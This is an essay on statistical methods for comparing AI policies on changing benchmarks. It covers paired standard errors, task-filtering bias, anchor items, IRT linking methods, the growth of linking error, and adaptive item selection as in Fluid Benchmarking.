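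If the two policies had attempted different sets of 200 items, scores of 60% and 68% would give a standard error of about 4.8 points, and the range would include zero. Pairing helps because an unusually easy or hard item affects both policies and mostly cancels out. How much it helps depends on how many items only one policy passes, which can't be worked out from the two scores. At the same scores, the new policy might have gained 16 items and lost none, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points, or gained 80 and lost 64, which gives 6.0 points. A benchmark's maintainers should therefore store the result for every item.

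The standard error also depends on the size of the slice. With the same proportions of gained and lost items, it shrinks with the square root of the number of items:

| Items in the slice | Standard error | Rough 95% range for a gain of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | −5 to 21 |
| 200 | 3.3 points | 2 to 14 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 5 to 11 |

Fifty items are enough to notice a collapse or a very large gain, but an 8-point gain could easily be luck. A thousand items would establish it beyond much doubt. Many improvements developers care about are smaller. Distinguishing a 2-point gain from zero at this rate of disagreement would take roughly 2,100 items, more than most agent benchmarks have. Developers often skip this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical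 tests to compare results.

Some of the 44 disagreements may be due to chance rather than the change of policy. If the old policy has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 items, two runs of it will disagree on about 20 of them. Running each policy several times on every item and comparing the averages reduces this noise. But the 200 items are only a sample of all the tasks of that kind, and the maintainers can reduce the uncertainty from that sampling only by adding items.

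### When too few tasks still separate the policies

A fixed slice becomes less useful for comparing policies as they improve. One study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated. If the old policy solves 195 of 200 items, a perfect new policy can gain only five. Five fair coin flips all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even this improvement would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

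It is hard to compare policies by dropping the items that no longer separate them, because different policies leave different items. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) wanted to predict from an agent's actions whether it would succeed, so they needed tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. They ran each task ten times and discarded it if every attempt had the same outcome. On BFCLv3, a test of how agents call software functions, this left 50 tasks in the held-out test set for DeepSeek-V3.2, 40 for Qwen3-Next-80B and 20 for GPT-5-mini. On AgentClinic, a set of medical tasks to which they applied a further filter, the test sets had 14, 13 and 13 tasks, respectively.

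The filter suited their purpose because they were comparing successes and failures within a task. A comparison of the three models on only the tasks that passed the filter for all of them would have at most 20 tasks on BFCLv3 and 13 on AgentClinic, and possibly far fewer, because the three sets may not overlap much. With 13 tasks and the rate of disagreement in the example above, the standard error would be about 13 points.

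The tasks that survive are unrepresentative as well as few. Suppose the old policy solves a task 5% of the time and the new policy solves it 95% of the time. That task is very strong evidence of improvement, but each policy has only a 40% chance of producing a mixed result in ten attempts, so the task survives for both only about 16% of the time. A task that the old policy never solves and the new one always solves is certain to be removed.

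To see what this does to a score, take a slice of 100 tasks:

| Number of tasks | Old policy's success rate | New policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

On the full slice, the old policy scores 50% and the new one 72%, a gain of 22 points. The filter keeps only the third row, where the gain is 10 points. If the new policy had not learned to solve the tasks in the second row, its gain would be only 2 points on the full slice but still 10 on the filtered slice. The filter can therefore make progress look smaller or larger than it was, and the filtered results don't show which.

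Choosing tasks by the old policy's results alone causes a different bias, which always favours the new policy. Imagine 100 tasks, each of which the old policy solves half the time. The maintainers run it once, retire the 50 or so tasks that it solved, and keep the rest because they still look hard. The old policy's recorded score on the remaining tasks is 0%. A new policy of the same ability would score about 50% on them, and so would the old policy on a second run. To avoid this, the maintainers can choose the tasks at random or by content before they see either policy's results, or run the old policy again after choosing. They can also keep the easy and impossible tasks, which add little information but ensure that the gain is still measured on the original set.

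### A fixed layer beside a changing one

NAEP responded to the anomaly by running two tests. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes how the programme split after 1986 into a long-term trend assessment, which kept the same booklets and procedures, and a main assessment, which could follow changes in what schools teach. Benchmark maintainers can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping an anchor layer of items that never change alongside a changing layer of new tasks. They then publish a separate result for each layer. For example, they might report a gain of 8 points, with a standard error of 3.3, on the anchor layer and a score of 55% on this month's new tasks, without comparing that score with last month's.

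This arrangement answers the objection that a frozen test becomes outdated, as long as readers don't expect the two layers to agree. NAEP's layers disagreed in science in 1996, when boys' advantage over girls at the middle of the distribution was 0.34 on a standardised scale for 13-year-olds in the trend assessment, but 0.13 for eighth-graders in the main one. Kolen suggests that the trend assessment's heavier use of multiple-choice questions may be partly responsible, but the cause is hard to isolate because the two assessments also differed in content and in how students were sampled. A benchmark with two layers can avoid some of this confusion by using the same harness, budget and scorer for both, so that only the tasks differ.

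A fixed layer is also hard to maintain for decades. NAEP dropped writing from the trend assessment after technical difficulties, and then science, where Stedman saw a clear need to modernise a test that had begun before the Hubble telescope. When staff revised the assessment in 2004, they had to replace some reading passages that discussed outdated issues, according to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*. Making questions public can also spoil an anchor layer. In the 1970s, scores were already higher on the NAEP questions that the programme had released. An anchor layer for AI systems probably has to stay private, and even then its items may not keep their difficulty.

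The harder limit is that anchor tasks can't measure skills that only the new tasks require. A gain on the anchor layer is evidence of progress on the kinds of task in that layer, but we need to know whether it carries over to other kinds. Liu and colleagues tested this with their office agents, using two methods that revised the agent's harness based on feedback from tasks with a single type of file, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. The agents then attempted 60 unseen tasks of that kind and 60 "cross-office" tasks, which involve several types of file that must be consistent with each other.

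| Method | Change on single-type tasks | Change on cross-office tasks | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +4.90 | +0.03 | +2.46 |
| AHE | +2.64 | −1.72 | +0.46 |

Each figure comes from one run, so some of these differences may be chance. But if the single-type tasks had been the anchor layer, both methods would have looked like improvements, even though one made no difference to the cross-office tasks and the other may have made the agent worse at them. A policy might also learn to coordinate several files without getting any better at single ones, and its anchor score would then stay the same. Averaging the two layers into one figure hides both cases, so Liu and colleagues report them separately.

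They could measure a change on the cross-office tasks only because they also ran the original harness on them. Without such a run, we can't tell from a score of 55% on the newest tasks whether the new skill has improved. The 1990 NAEP report recommended using new questions for long-range trends only once they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. For a benchmark, this means freezing some of this year's new tasks and giving them again next year, when a gain on them can first be measured. Each batch then becomes its own fixed slice. Gains on different slices can't simply be added, because eight points on one followed by five on a harder one don't make thirteen on either. Joining them into one series requires linking.

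## Linking changing tests through anchor items

A fixed slice compares policies only on the items that stay. Testing programmes also use repeated items to work out how the old scale relates to the new one, so that answers to all the other items count towards the comparison too. Most of a test can then change from year to year, as long as the forms share enough items and those items keep their difficulty.

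### The anchor-test design

The SAT, the American college admission test, was an early example of linking through anchor items. It had two editions in 1938 and began adjusting scores through a common anchor in 1941, according to Moses. In this design, two groups take different forms of the test, and both answer the same anchor items. Specialists call it the non-equivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design because the groups may differ in ability. The anchor results show how far the groups differ, and any remaining score difference must come from the forms.

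Suppose last year's policies averaged 60% on the old form and 50% on the anchors, while this year's average 60% on the new form and 65% on the anchors. This year's policies are better, and since they scored no higher on the new form than last year's did on the old one, the new form must be harder. This conclusion assumes that their lead on the anchors would carry over to the rest of the old form, which they never attempted. Every version of the design requires a similar assumption about the form that a group did not take.

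The anchors can be ordinary items scattered through both forms, or they can make up a separate section that doesn't count towards the score. Human test takers may try less hard on a separate section if they recognise it. For a benchmark, mixing anchors with the new tasks seems better, because an agent then attempts both under the same harness and budget. Moses recommends putting mixed-in anchors at similar positions on both forms.

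Testing specialists reserve "equating" for highly reliable forms with the same content and testing conditions, so that test takers have no reason to prefer one form to another. A benchmark whose maintainers deliberately add harder tasks doesn't meet that standard and is closer to vertical scaling in schools, where tests get harder with each grade and common items link them on one scale of growth. Scores on such a scale are comparable but not interchangeable, and they depend partly on how the analysts built the scale.

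### Calibrating together, or holding the anchors fixed

The most direct way to use the anchors is concurrent calibration, which treats all the forms as one large test. We put the answers into a single table, with a row for each policy and a column for each item that appeared on any form, and leave a cell empty where a policy wasn't given the item. An anchor has one column, so it gets one difficulty and one discrimination for all periods. We fix the average ability of the first year's policies at 0 and their standard deviation at 1, leave both free for later years, and fit the whole model at once. This puts all the abilities and difficulties on the first year's scale.

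The drawback of concurrent calibration is that each new form requires refitting the whole history, which can change published scores. The fit can also fail. Fischer, Rohm and colleagues (2021), in *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests*, simulated students who took four 25-item tests over several years, with consecutive tests sharing three to nine items. Concurrent calibration reached a solution in only 50.8% of the runs, while calibrating the tests one at a time always did. Part of the reason may be that Fischer and colleagues used a different algorithm for the concurrent fits because they needed so much computation.

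Alternatively, we can use fixed parameter calibration. We calibrate the old form first and record the difficulty and discrimination of each anchor. When the new form arrives, we hold the anchors at those values and estimate only the new items' parameters and the average and spread of the new policies' abilities. This never changes old scores, which is convenient for a public leaderboard. But any error in the old anchor estimates becomes a permanent part of the scale. And since the anchors' parameters are fixed, we can't tell from the fitted values whether an anchor has become easier.

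### Calibrating separately and converting

We can also calibrate each form on its own and convert the results afterwards. Each anchor then has two sets of parameters, one on each scale. Because a calibration leaves the zero and the unit of its scale free, the two sets should differ only by a stretch A and a shift B, apart from estimation error:

θ_old = A·θ_new + B, b_old = A·b_new + B, a_old = a_new / A.

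The simplest way to find A and B is the mean–sigma method. It compares the spread and the average of the anchor difficulties on the two scales:

A = SD(b_old) / SD(b_new), B = mean(b_old) − A × mean(b_new).

For example, take three anchors with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.3, −0.5 and 0.3 on the new one. The old difficulties have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the new ones have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. So A = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and B = 0 − 1.25 × (−0.5) = 0.625. The conversion returns each anchor to its old place:

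| Anchor | Old scale | New scale | New scale after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | −1.3 | 1.25 × (−1.3) + 0.625 = −1 |
| Medium | 0 | −0.5 | 1.25 × (−0.5) + 0.625 = 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.3 | 1.25 × 0.3 + 0.625 = 1 |

Suppose the best old policy had an ability of 0.5 on the old scale, and the best new policy has 0.4 on the new scale. On the old scale, the new policy's ability is 1.25 × 0.4 + 0.625 = 1.125, which is 0.625 higher than the best old policy's. Comparing 0.4 with 0.5 directly would make this gain look like a small fall. The anchors appeared easier in the new calibration because this year's policies are stronger on average, and the software had set their average ability to 0 again.

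We can check the conversion on the medium anchor. If its discrimination is 1 on the old scale, the old policy solves it with a probability of logistic(0.5), or 62%, and the new policy with a probability of logistic(1.125), or 75%. On the new scale, the same anchor has a discrimination of 1.25 and a difficulty of −0.5. The new policy's logit is then 1.25 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 1.125, so its predicted probability is still 75%. The conversion also works for items that no old policy has attempted. A new task with a difficulty of 1.1 on the new scale has a difficulty of 2.0 on the old one, one logit harder than the hardest anchor.

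Real anchors never line up this neatly. If the new calibration had put the easy anchor at −2.1 instead of −1.3, A would be about 0.82 and B about 0.63, and the new policy would be at 0.95 instead of 1.125. The same error would move a policy at 2 on the new scale much further, from 3.1 down to 2.3. Such errors are common with very easy items, because when nearly every policy solves an item, it is hard to tell from the data whether the item is easy or extremely easy.

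### Matching curves instead of difficulties

The two estimates for the easy anchor look far apart as numbers, but they imply fairly similar behaviour. With a discrimination of 1.25, a policy at 0.4 has an 89% chance of solving an item at −1.3 and a 96% chance of solving one at −2.1. Curve-matching methods take advantage of this by comparing chances of success rather than difficulties. For each anchor j, write the old curve and the converted new curve as

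P_old,j(θ) = logistic(a_old,j (θ − b_old,j)),

P_conv,j(θ) = logistic((a_new,j / A)(θ − A·b_new,j − B)).

Haebara's method chooses the A and B that make each anchor's two curves agree as closely as possible, over a range of abilities:

minimise Σ_θ Σ_j [P_old,j(θ) − P_conv,j(θ)]².

The Stocking–Lord method adds up the curves first, and compares the expected number of anchors solved:

minimise Σ_θ [Σ_j P_old,j(θ) − Σ_j P_conv,j(θ)]².

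Errors on different anchors can cancel in the Stocking–Lord sum but not in Haebara's. Suppose that at some ability the converted curve is five percentage points too high for one anchor and five too low for another. Haebara's sum grows by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, while the Stocking–Lord sum doesn't grow.

Briggs, in *IRT Equating using mirt*, compared several methods, including mean–sigma and Stocking–Lord, on one set of simulated answers. Two groups of 500 students took 20-item forms with ten items in common. The second group had a true average ability of 0.5 and a true standard deviation of 0.8, on a scale where the first group had 0 and 1. Separate calibration put both groups at 0 and 1, hiding the difference. The methods then recovered the second group's position as follows:

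| Method | Average (true value 0.50) | Standard deviation (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean–sigma | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Stocking–Lord | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Anchors held at old values | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Concurrent calibration | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The mean–sigma method did worst because of a few easy anchors. One anchor's estimated difficulty fell from −0.92 in the first calibration to −3.34 in the second, which inflated the spread of the new difficulties and made A too small. All the methods underestimated the second group's spread, and Briggs warns that a single data set of this size is noisy.

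The differences were smaller in a much larger simulation. In *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026) compared five methods under 400 combinations of test length, share of anchors, number of test takers and chance of guessing correctly. They concluded that the choice of method matters little overall, although curve matching estimated abilities better on average. The correlation between true and estimated ability was 0.88 with Haebara's method and 0.87 with Stocking–Lord, against 0.81 with mean–sigma. Curve matching takes hardly any more computation, so there seems little reason to use mean–sigma except as a quick check.

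### How many anchors, and which ones

The traditional advice is to use at least 20 anchors, or 20% of the test, but fewer have sometimes been enough. Weber and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which ten shared items were enough alongside 45 unshared ones, but five were not. In the simulation by Fischer and colleagues, even three anchors out of 25 worked well when the one-parameter model was exactly right. When the items differed in discrimination and the model did not account for this, three anchors gave estimates of the average that were too low, and the error built up from one test to the next. Fischer and colleagues suggest using seven anchors out of 25 in that case.

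The right number of anchors also depends on how much information each one gives. In the one-parameter model, one answer gives p(1 − p) units of information about the gap between a policy's ability and an item's difficulty, where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%. An anchor that this year's policies nearly always solve therefore gives about a fifth as much information as one they solve half the time, so 20 saturated anchors give about as much as four of the latter. Students' ability changes slowly enough for one set of anchors to suit both years, but AI systems may improve so much in a year that maintainers should include some anchors that almost no current policy can solve, because those will be informative later.

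Fischer and colleagues say that, as a general rule, anchors have to span the abilities of both groups, and they placed theirs between the two. Moses adds that anchors should have about the same average difficulty as the whole test, though their difficulties can be less spread out. Weber and colleagues found that highly discriminating anchors help, while items that test takers can guess make every estimate worse. Coding tasks with thorough tests are probably hard to guess, unlike multiple-choice questions.

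The anchors' content is at least as important. Suppose a benchmark is half Python and half Go, and over a year policies gain one logit in Python and nothing in Go. If all the anchors are Python tasks, the new policies will appear to have gained one logit overall, twice their average gain across the two languages. The new Go tasks will also look a logit harder than they are, because policies rated much better still fail them. Nothing in the anchors' own results would look wrong. With anchors from both languages in proportion, the average would be about right. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, similarly recommends choosing the common items or systems by design, across the earlier range of scores and across model families.

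### Linking error

A and B are estimates, so the margin of error of any gain should include their errors. The one-parameter model needs only the shift B, and the simplest estimate of it is the average of b_old − b_new over the anchors. If these differences have a standard deviation of s across m anchors, the standard error of the link is about s / √m. With s = 0.3 logits and nine anchors, that is 0.10 logits. Testing more policies reduces the scatter that comes from imprecise difficulty estimates. Some scatter also arises because new policies have become unusually good at some anchors and not at others, and only adding anchors reduces the error this causes in the link.

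If the errors are independent, the standard error of a gain between two policies is

√(SE_old² + SE_new² + SE_link²).

If each policy's ability has a standard error of 0.15, a link error of 0.10 raises the standard error of the difference between an old and a new policy only from 0.21 to 0.23. But every new policy shares the same link error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If we compare the averages of 50 old and 50 new policies, the measurement errors of the individual policies largely cancel and contribute only about 0.03, while the link still contributes 0.10. A leaderboard could therefore rank this year's policies precisely but give only an imprecise estimate of how far they are ahead of last year's.

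Where the link also has a stretch, its contribution depends on the policy. The variance is

Var(B) + θ_new² Var(A) + 2θ_new Cov(A, B),

so far from the middle of the new scale an error in A dominates. The policies at the frontier, which interest people most, have the least certain position on the old scale. We saw this with the misplaced easy anchor, which cost the policy at 2 about five times as much as the policy at 0.4.

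Errors also accumulate when each form links only to the one before. In the worked example, suppose a third form converts to the second form's scale with A = 0.8 and B = 0.6. A policy at 0 on the third scale is at 0.6 on the second, and at 1.25 × 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.375 on the first. Any error in the second link is therefore multiplied by 1.25 on the first scale. If every link is only a shift, with an independent error of 0.10, the error after k links is 0.10 × √k. After a year of monthly updates it is about 0.35 logits, enough to hide a modest improvement. In simulations by Fischer and colleagues with 500 students per test, the typical error in the average ability rose from 0.06 on the second test to 0.08 on the third and 0.10 on the fourth. With 3,000 students it stayed at 0.04 or below. These figures include error from the sampling of students as well as from the link.

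Established programmes reduce this problem by linking each new form to several old ones. From 1994 to 2016, each new form of the SAT was linked to four earlier forms. With four links, a single bad one does less damage and stands out from the other three. This precaution made sense because an earlier study had found drift in both the verbal and mathematics scales between 1963 and 1973. Moses notes that drift tends to get worse when a programme issues new forms often and gives each one to fewer people, conditions that largely apply to a monthly AI benchmark.

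### The Duolingo English Test

Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, worked in conditions closer to those of a constantly changing benchmark. They studied the Duolingo English Test, an online language test that generates many of its items automatically, chooses items adaptively, and keeps changing its item bank. They wanted the same result as calibrating all the accumulated answers together, but without refitting the old answers every time. They used four consecutive quarters of real data, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test takers.

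They first calibrated each quarter separately. Their model predicts an item's parameters from features of its content and then corrects the prediction with the answers, so even a rarely used item has an estimate. The output is a large number of draws from the posterior distribution, each a plausible set of values for all the item parameters given the data. The third quarter's scale served as the reference for the other three.

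Next, Jewsbury and colleagues removed any anchor for which the calculation had not settled on stable values in either quarter. They fitted a provisional mean–sigma link to the rest, removed the tenth of the anchors furthest from it, and fitted the link again, for up to five rounds. Each round removes the worst tenth even if those anchors are only slightly off. A bank of this size can lose that many, but a benchmark with 20 anchors would lose two in a round. The filter also works only if the anchors that have changed are a minority. If most of the anchors had become easier together, the provisional link would shift with them, and the filter might remove the few that had stayed the same.

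They then linked the quarters with a modified version of Haebara's method. They gave more weight to anchors with more answers, and counted large discrepancies roughly in proportion to their size instead of their square, so that a few odd anchors could not shift the link much. They repeated the link for each of 200 posterior draws. Each draw has slightly different anchor parameters and so gives a slightly different A and B, which they applied to all the items in that draw. The spread of the converted values therefore includes the uncertainty of the link. It also reflects the correlation between errors in the link and errors in the items, which come from the same answers. The simple formula for the error of a gain treats these errors as independent.

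The last step combines the four quarters into one estimate for each item. Multiplying the four distributions would count the prediction from the item's features four times, because each distribution already contains it. For instance, if the prediction has a precision (the inverse of the variance) of 1 and each quarter's answers add 0.25, multiplying gives a total precision of 4 × 1.25 = 5, when it should be 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. The standard error would then be 0.45 instead of 0.71. Jewsbury and colleagues therefore subtract the four predictions and put back a single one that combines them. Where the subtraction leaves no valid estimate, they use the combined prediction alone.

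To test the procedure, they also fitted all four quarters in one run, with a separate ability distribution for each quarter. The two sets of estimates correlated at .998 for the difficulty-type parameters and .991 for the log discriminations, with typical differences of 0.129 and 0.081. The procedure slightly understated the uncertainty, with standard deviations 91% to 98% of those from the pooled run. For difficulty, the shortfall was largest for the items with the fewest answers. The comparison left out the 1.9% of parameter estimates that had not converged. The quarterly averages of ability, a separate check on the links, differed by at most 0.08 units.

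This is good evidence that separate calibrations with careful linking can replace a demanding joint fit. It doesn't show that the anchors kept their difficulty, because the joint fit also assumes they did. Jewsbury and colleagues' method does assume less about the anchors than carrying forward each item's old parameters would, since individual items can change as long as the set as a whole stays the same.

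The procedure also assumes that each quarter has different test takers, because it would otherwise count some people's answers more than once. This assumption fits AI benchmarks badly, since the same models often appear in successive releases of a leaderboard. Those models can themselves link the tests, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), where every model answers every item, but an analyst could not apply this procedure to them without modifying it.

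### Anchors for language-model leaderboards

In January 2025, Federiakin proposed linking the two versions of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Scores from the two versions were not comparable because the second used harder benchmarks. He regards BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, as partly comparable across the versions. His proposal is a form of concurrent calibration with whole tasks as the anchors. It would take the models' scores on each task, hold the parameters of the common tasks equal in both versions, and estimate a general ability that analysts could follow over time, even as new tasks replace solved ones.

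Federiakin did not carry it out, and anyone who tried would first have to check how many tasks are identical in both versions. The statistical model must also fit each version before anyone can link them. His model fitted the first version poorly, and his attempts to improve it failed to converge.

The larger obstacle is the number of models. The Duolingo study had hundreds of thousands of test takers per quarter, while a new agent benchmark may have results for 30 policies. Weber and colleagues simulated groups this small. The correlation between true and estimated item parameters, averaged over their conditions, was:

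| Test takers per form | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

They consider 25 or 50 test takers too few and recommend at least 500 per form when the results have serious consequences. A maintainer with 30 policies probably can't estimate discriminations reliably and has to use the one-parameter model, which needs fewer test takers but assumes that all items separate policies equally well.

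Even these figures may be too optimistic for language models, because the simulated test takers were independent of one another. Many models are fine-tuned from the same base model or trained on similar data, and they tend to fail on the same items. Suppose a leaderboard has 60 models in 12 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5 after allowing for ability. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 60 models provide about as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent ones. Federiakin adds that nobody has defined the population of language models to sample from, and that an item may work differently for different types of model.

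Maintainers need many policies to calibrate an item, but once the anchors have good parameters, they can hold those parameters fixed and place a single new policy on the old scale from its answers to the anchors alone. They can calibrate the new tasks later, when enough policies have attempted them. Calibrating anchors is already possible for MMLU, where Takayama and Shimizu had thousands of model entries. For agent benchmarks, it would require running hundreds of cheap open models on the anchor tasks, and many of those models might solve none of the tasks that are hard enough to separate the best policies.

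## Choosing items for each model from a calibrated bank

Maintainers can place a new policy on an existing scale without giving every policy the same calibrated anchors. If they calibrate a whole bank of items, each policy can attempt the ones that suit it, and nobody has to pay for a strong agent to repeat easy tasks. School examiners call this computerised adaptive testing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, mainly to track them through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

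### Selection, scoring and aggregation

Hofmann and colleagues divide an evaluation into three operations. Selection determines which items a policy attempts, scoring marks each answer, and aggregation combines the marks into one result. An ordinary accuracy score selects every item, gives each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean. Fluid Benchmarking keeps the same scoring but selects different items for different policies and replaces the mean with an estimate of ability.

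The bank came from six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each, using public results for 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. A single scale for all six gave less valid results. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, which would have formed clusters of near-copies. A sample of 102 is small. In simulations by Weber and colleagues, 100 test takers per form gave fairly good estimates of difficulty but poor estimates of discrimination. The prior distributions Hofmann and colleagues put on the parameters probably help, but some of the discrimination estimates are likely to be far from their true values.

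After calibration, the item parameters stay fixed. To estimate a new policy's ability, we look for the θ that makes its actual answers most probable. If u_j is 1 for a correct answer to item j and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of all the answers is

L(θ) = ∏_j P_j(θ)^(u_j) · (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − u_j), where P_j(θ) = logistic(a_j(θ − b_j)).

If a policy has answered every item correctly so far, the likelihood L keeps rising with ability θ, so the ability estimate would be infinite. Fluid Benchmarking therefore multiplies L by a prior, a distribution that makes extreme abilities unlikely until there is evidence for them.

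### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer can locate a policy on the ability scale. In the one-parameter model it is the p(1 − p) of the previous section, and the two-parameter model adds the discrimination:

I = a²P(1 − P).

At its peak, where the item's difficulty equals the policy's ability, the information is a²/4. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. For items with a = 1.5, this gives:

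| Item difficulty | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error after 50 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to ability | 50% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 50 |
| 1 unit too easy | 82% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 84 |
| 2 units too easy | 95% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 277 |
| 3 units too easy | 99% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1,150 |

Items that are too hard give the same information as items that are too easy by the same distance. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to a bank of medical questions, calculates reliability from the standard error as 1 − SE². By that formula, the 50 well-matched items have a reliability of 0.96, and the 50 items that are two units too easy have a reliability of 0.80.

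The information formula squares discrimination, so a well-matched item with a = 3 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1.5. But when the items' difficulty is two units away from the policy's ability, the steeper item gives only 0.02 and the flatter one 0.10. A very steep item is therefore a poor choice while the ability estimate is still rough.

Selecting items by information also tends to make the calculated standard error too small. Discriminations are estimates, and selecting the highest estimates tends to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. This problem should be worst with a large bank and few calibration models.

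### The selection loop

*Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) describes a loop for choosing items. It starts with an item of average difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then gives the model the unused item that provides the most information at that estimate, and updates the estimate using all the answers so far. The selection and update repeat until the model has used up its budget of items.

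For example, suppose every item in the bank has a = 1.5 and the prior is bell-shaped, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first item has difficulty 0. If the policy solves it, the estimate rises to 0.49, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.5. A correct answer to that item raises the estimate to 0.87, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.13. The steps get smaller as evidence accumulates.

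The loop can also stop at a target standard error instead of a fixed number of items. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on HellaSwag with the open model OLMo1-7B, stopping once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items at the beginning of training and more than 80 midway through, so a fixed budget of 50 would have been more than needed at the beginning and too small by the middle.

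### Different items on one scale

Suppose an early checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) attempts 50 items of difficulty −1 and solves 30. A late checkpoint attempts 50 items of difficulty 1 and also solves 30. Both have an accuracy of 60%. If all the items have a = 1.5, and we ignore the prior, the early checkpoint's ability is −0.73 and the late one's is 1.27. The gain is 2.0 units, with a standard error of about 0.27. The bank also supplies a prediction for the two combinations that nobody ran:

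| | Easy items (b = −1) | Hard items (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 60%, observed | 7%, predicted |
| Late checkpoint | 97%, predicted | 60%, observed |

The two checkpoints have no items in common, but their scores are on the same scale because a single calibration covered all the items. This is Fluid Benchmarking's main contribution to comparability. The method is the previous section's fixed parameter calibration with every item in the bank serving as an anchor, so it needs the same assumption that an item's parameters also hold for the new policy.

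Like the ShoppingBench loop, Fluid Benchmarking keeps success rates near 50%, but it retains the difficulty of each chosen item, so the score still shows a model's improvement. It also avoids the bias of retiring only the tasks a policy solved, because the estimate includes every answer, right or wrong.

Scores share a scale only if they are calculated with the same item parameters. Truong, Tu and colleagues published a bank that others can use in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*. They estimated the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions in 22 datasets from the results of 183 models, and built adaptive testing into HELM. They used the one-parameter model, which doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each question and so can't overestimate it. In a trial on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments, adaptive selection estimated the ability of Llama 3.1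 8B, which they had left out of the calibration, more accurately than random selection did over the first 200 questions.

With adaptive selection, two policies may receive few of the same items, which prevents the paired comparison that a fixed slice allows. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, lists this among the drawbacks of adaptive methods and recommends publishing a complete log of the items each model received. It also points out that testing in sequence takes longer. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, but 50 agent tasks of an hour each would take about two days in sequence and about an hour in parallel.

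### The pretraining experiment

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose developers had released checkpoints: Amber-6.7B, OLMo1-7B, OLMo2-7B, Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and K2-65B. They evaluated between 61 and 94 checkpoints of each model on all six benchmarks, for a total of 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark. They had removed these models and their close relatives from the calibration data.

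They used three measures of quality. Rank distance measures validity as the number of places between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank by accuracy on another that tests the same capability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. Total variation is the sum of the absolute changes between successive checkpoints, divided by the net change over the whole run, so a steady rise scores about 1 and a jagged curve scores much more. Monotonicity is the rank correlation between checkpoint order and score, and equals 1 if the score rises at every step.

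To separate the effects of the two changes, Hofmann and colleagues also tested a version that estimates ability from random items. The averages were:

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| | Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Total variation (lower is better) | Random items, accuracy | 29.0 | 10.2 |
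| | Random items, ability | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| | Random items, ability | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Hofmann and colleagues credit the gain in validity to item response theory and the smoother curves to adaptive selection. The figures for 500 items fit this well, since estimating ability accounts for nearly all the improvement in rank distance and selection accounts for the whole reduction in total variation. With only 10 items the division is less clear, because selection contributes 4.0 of the 9.9 places gained in rank distance and estimating ability smooths the curve more than selection does.

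The benefit was largest for small budgets, as expected, since a few badly chosen items can distort a small test. But Fluid Benchmarking with 50 items also did better on all three measures than accuracy on the full benchmarks. Surprisingly, the full benchmarks had a total variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items, although a larger test should be less noisy. A likely reason is that this measure is divided by the net change, which is tiny when a model hardly improves on a benchmark, so a few flat curves may dominate the average.

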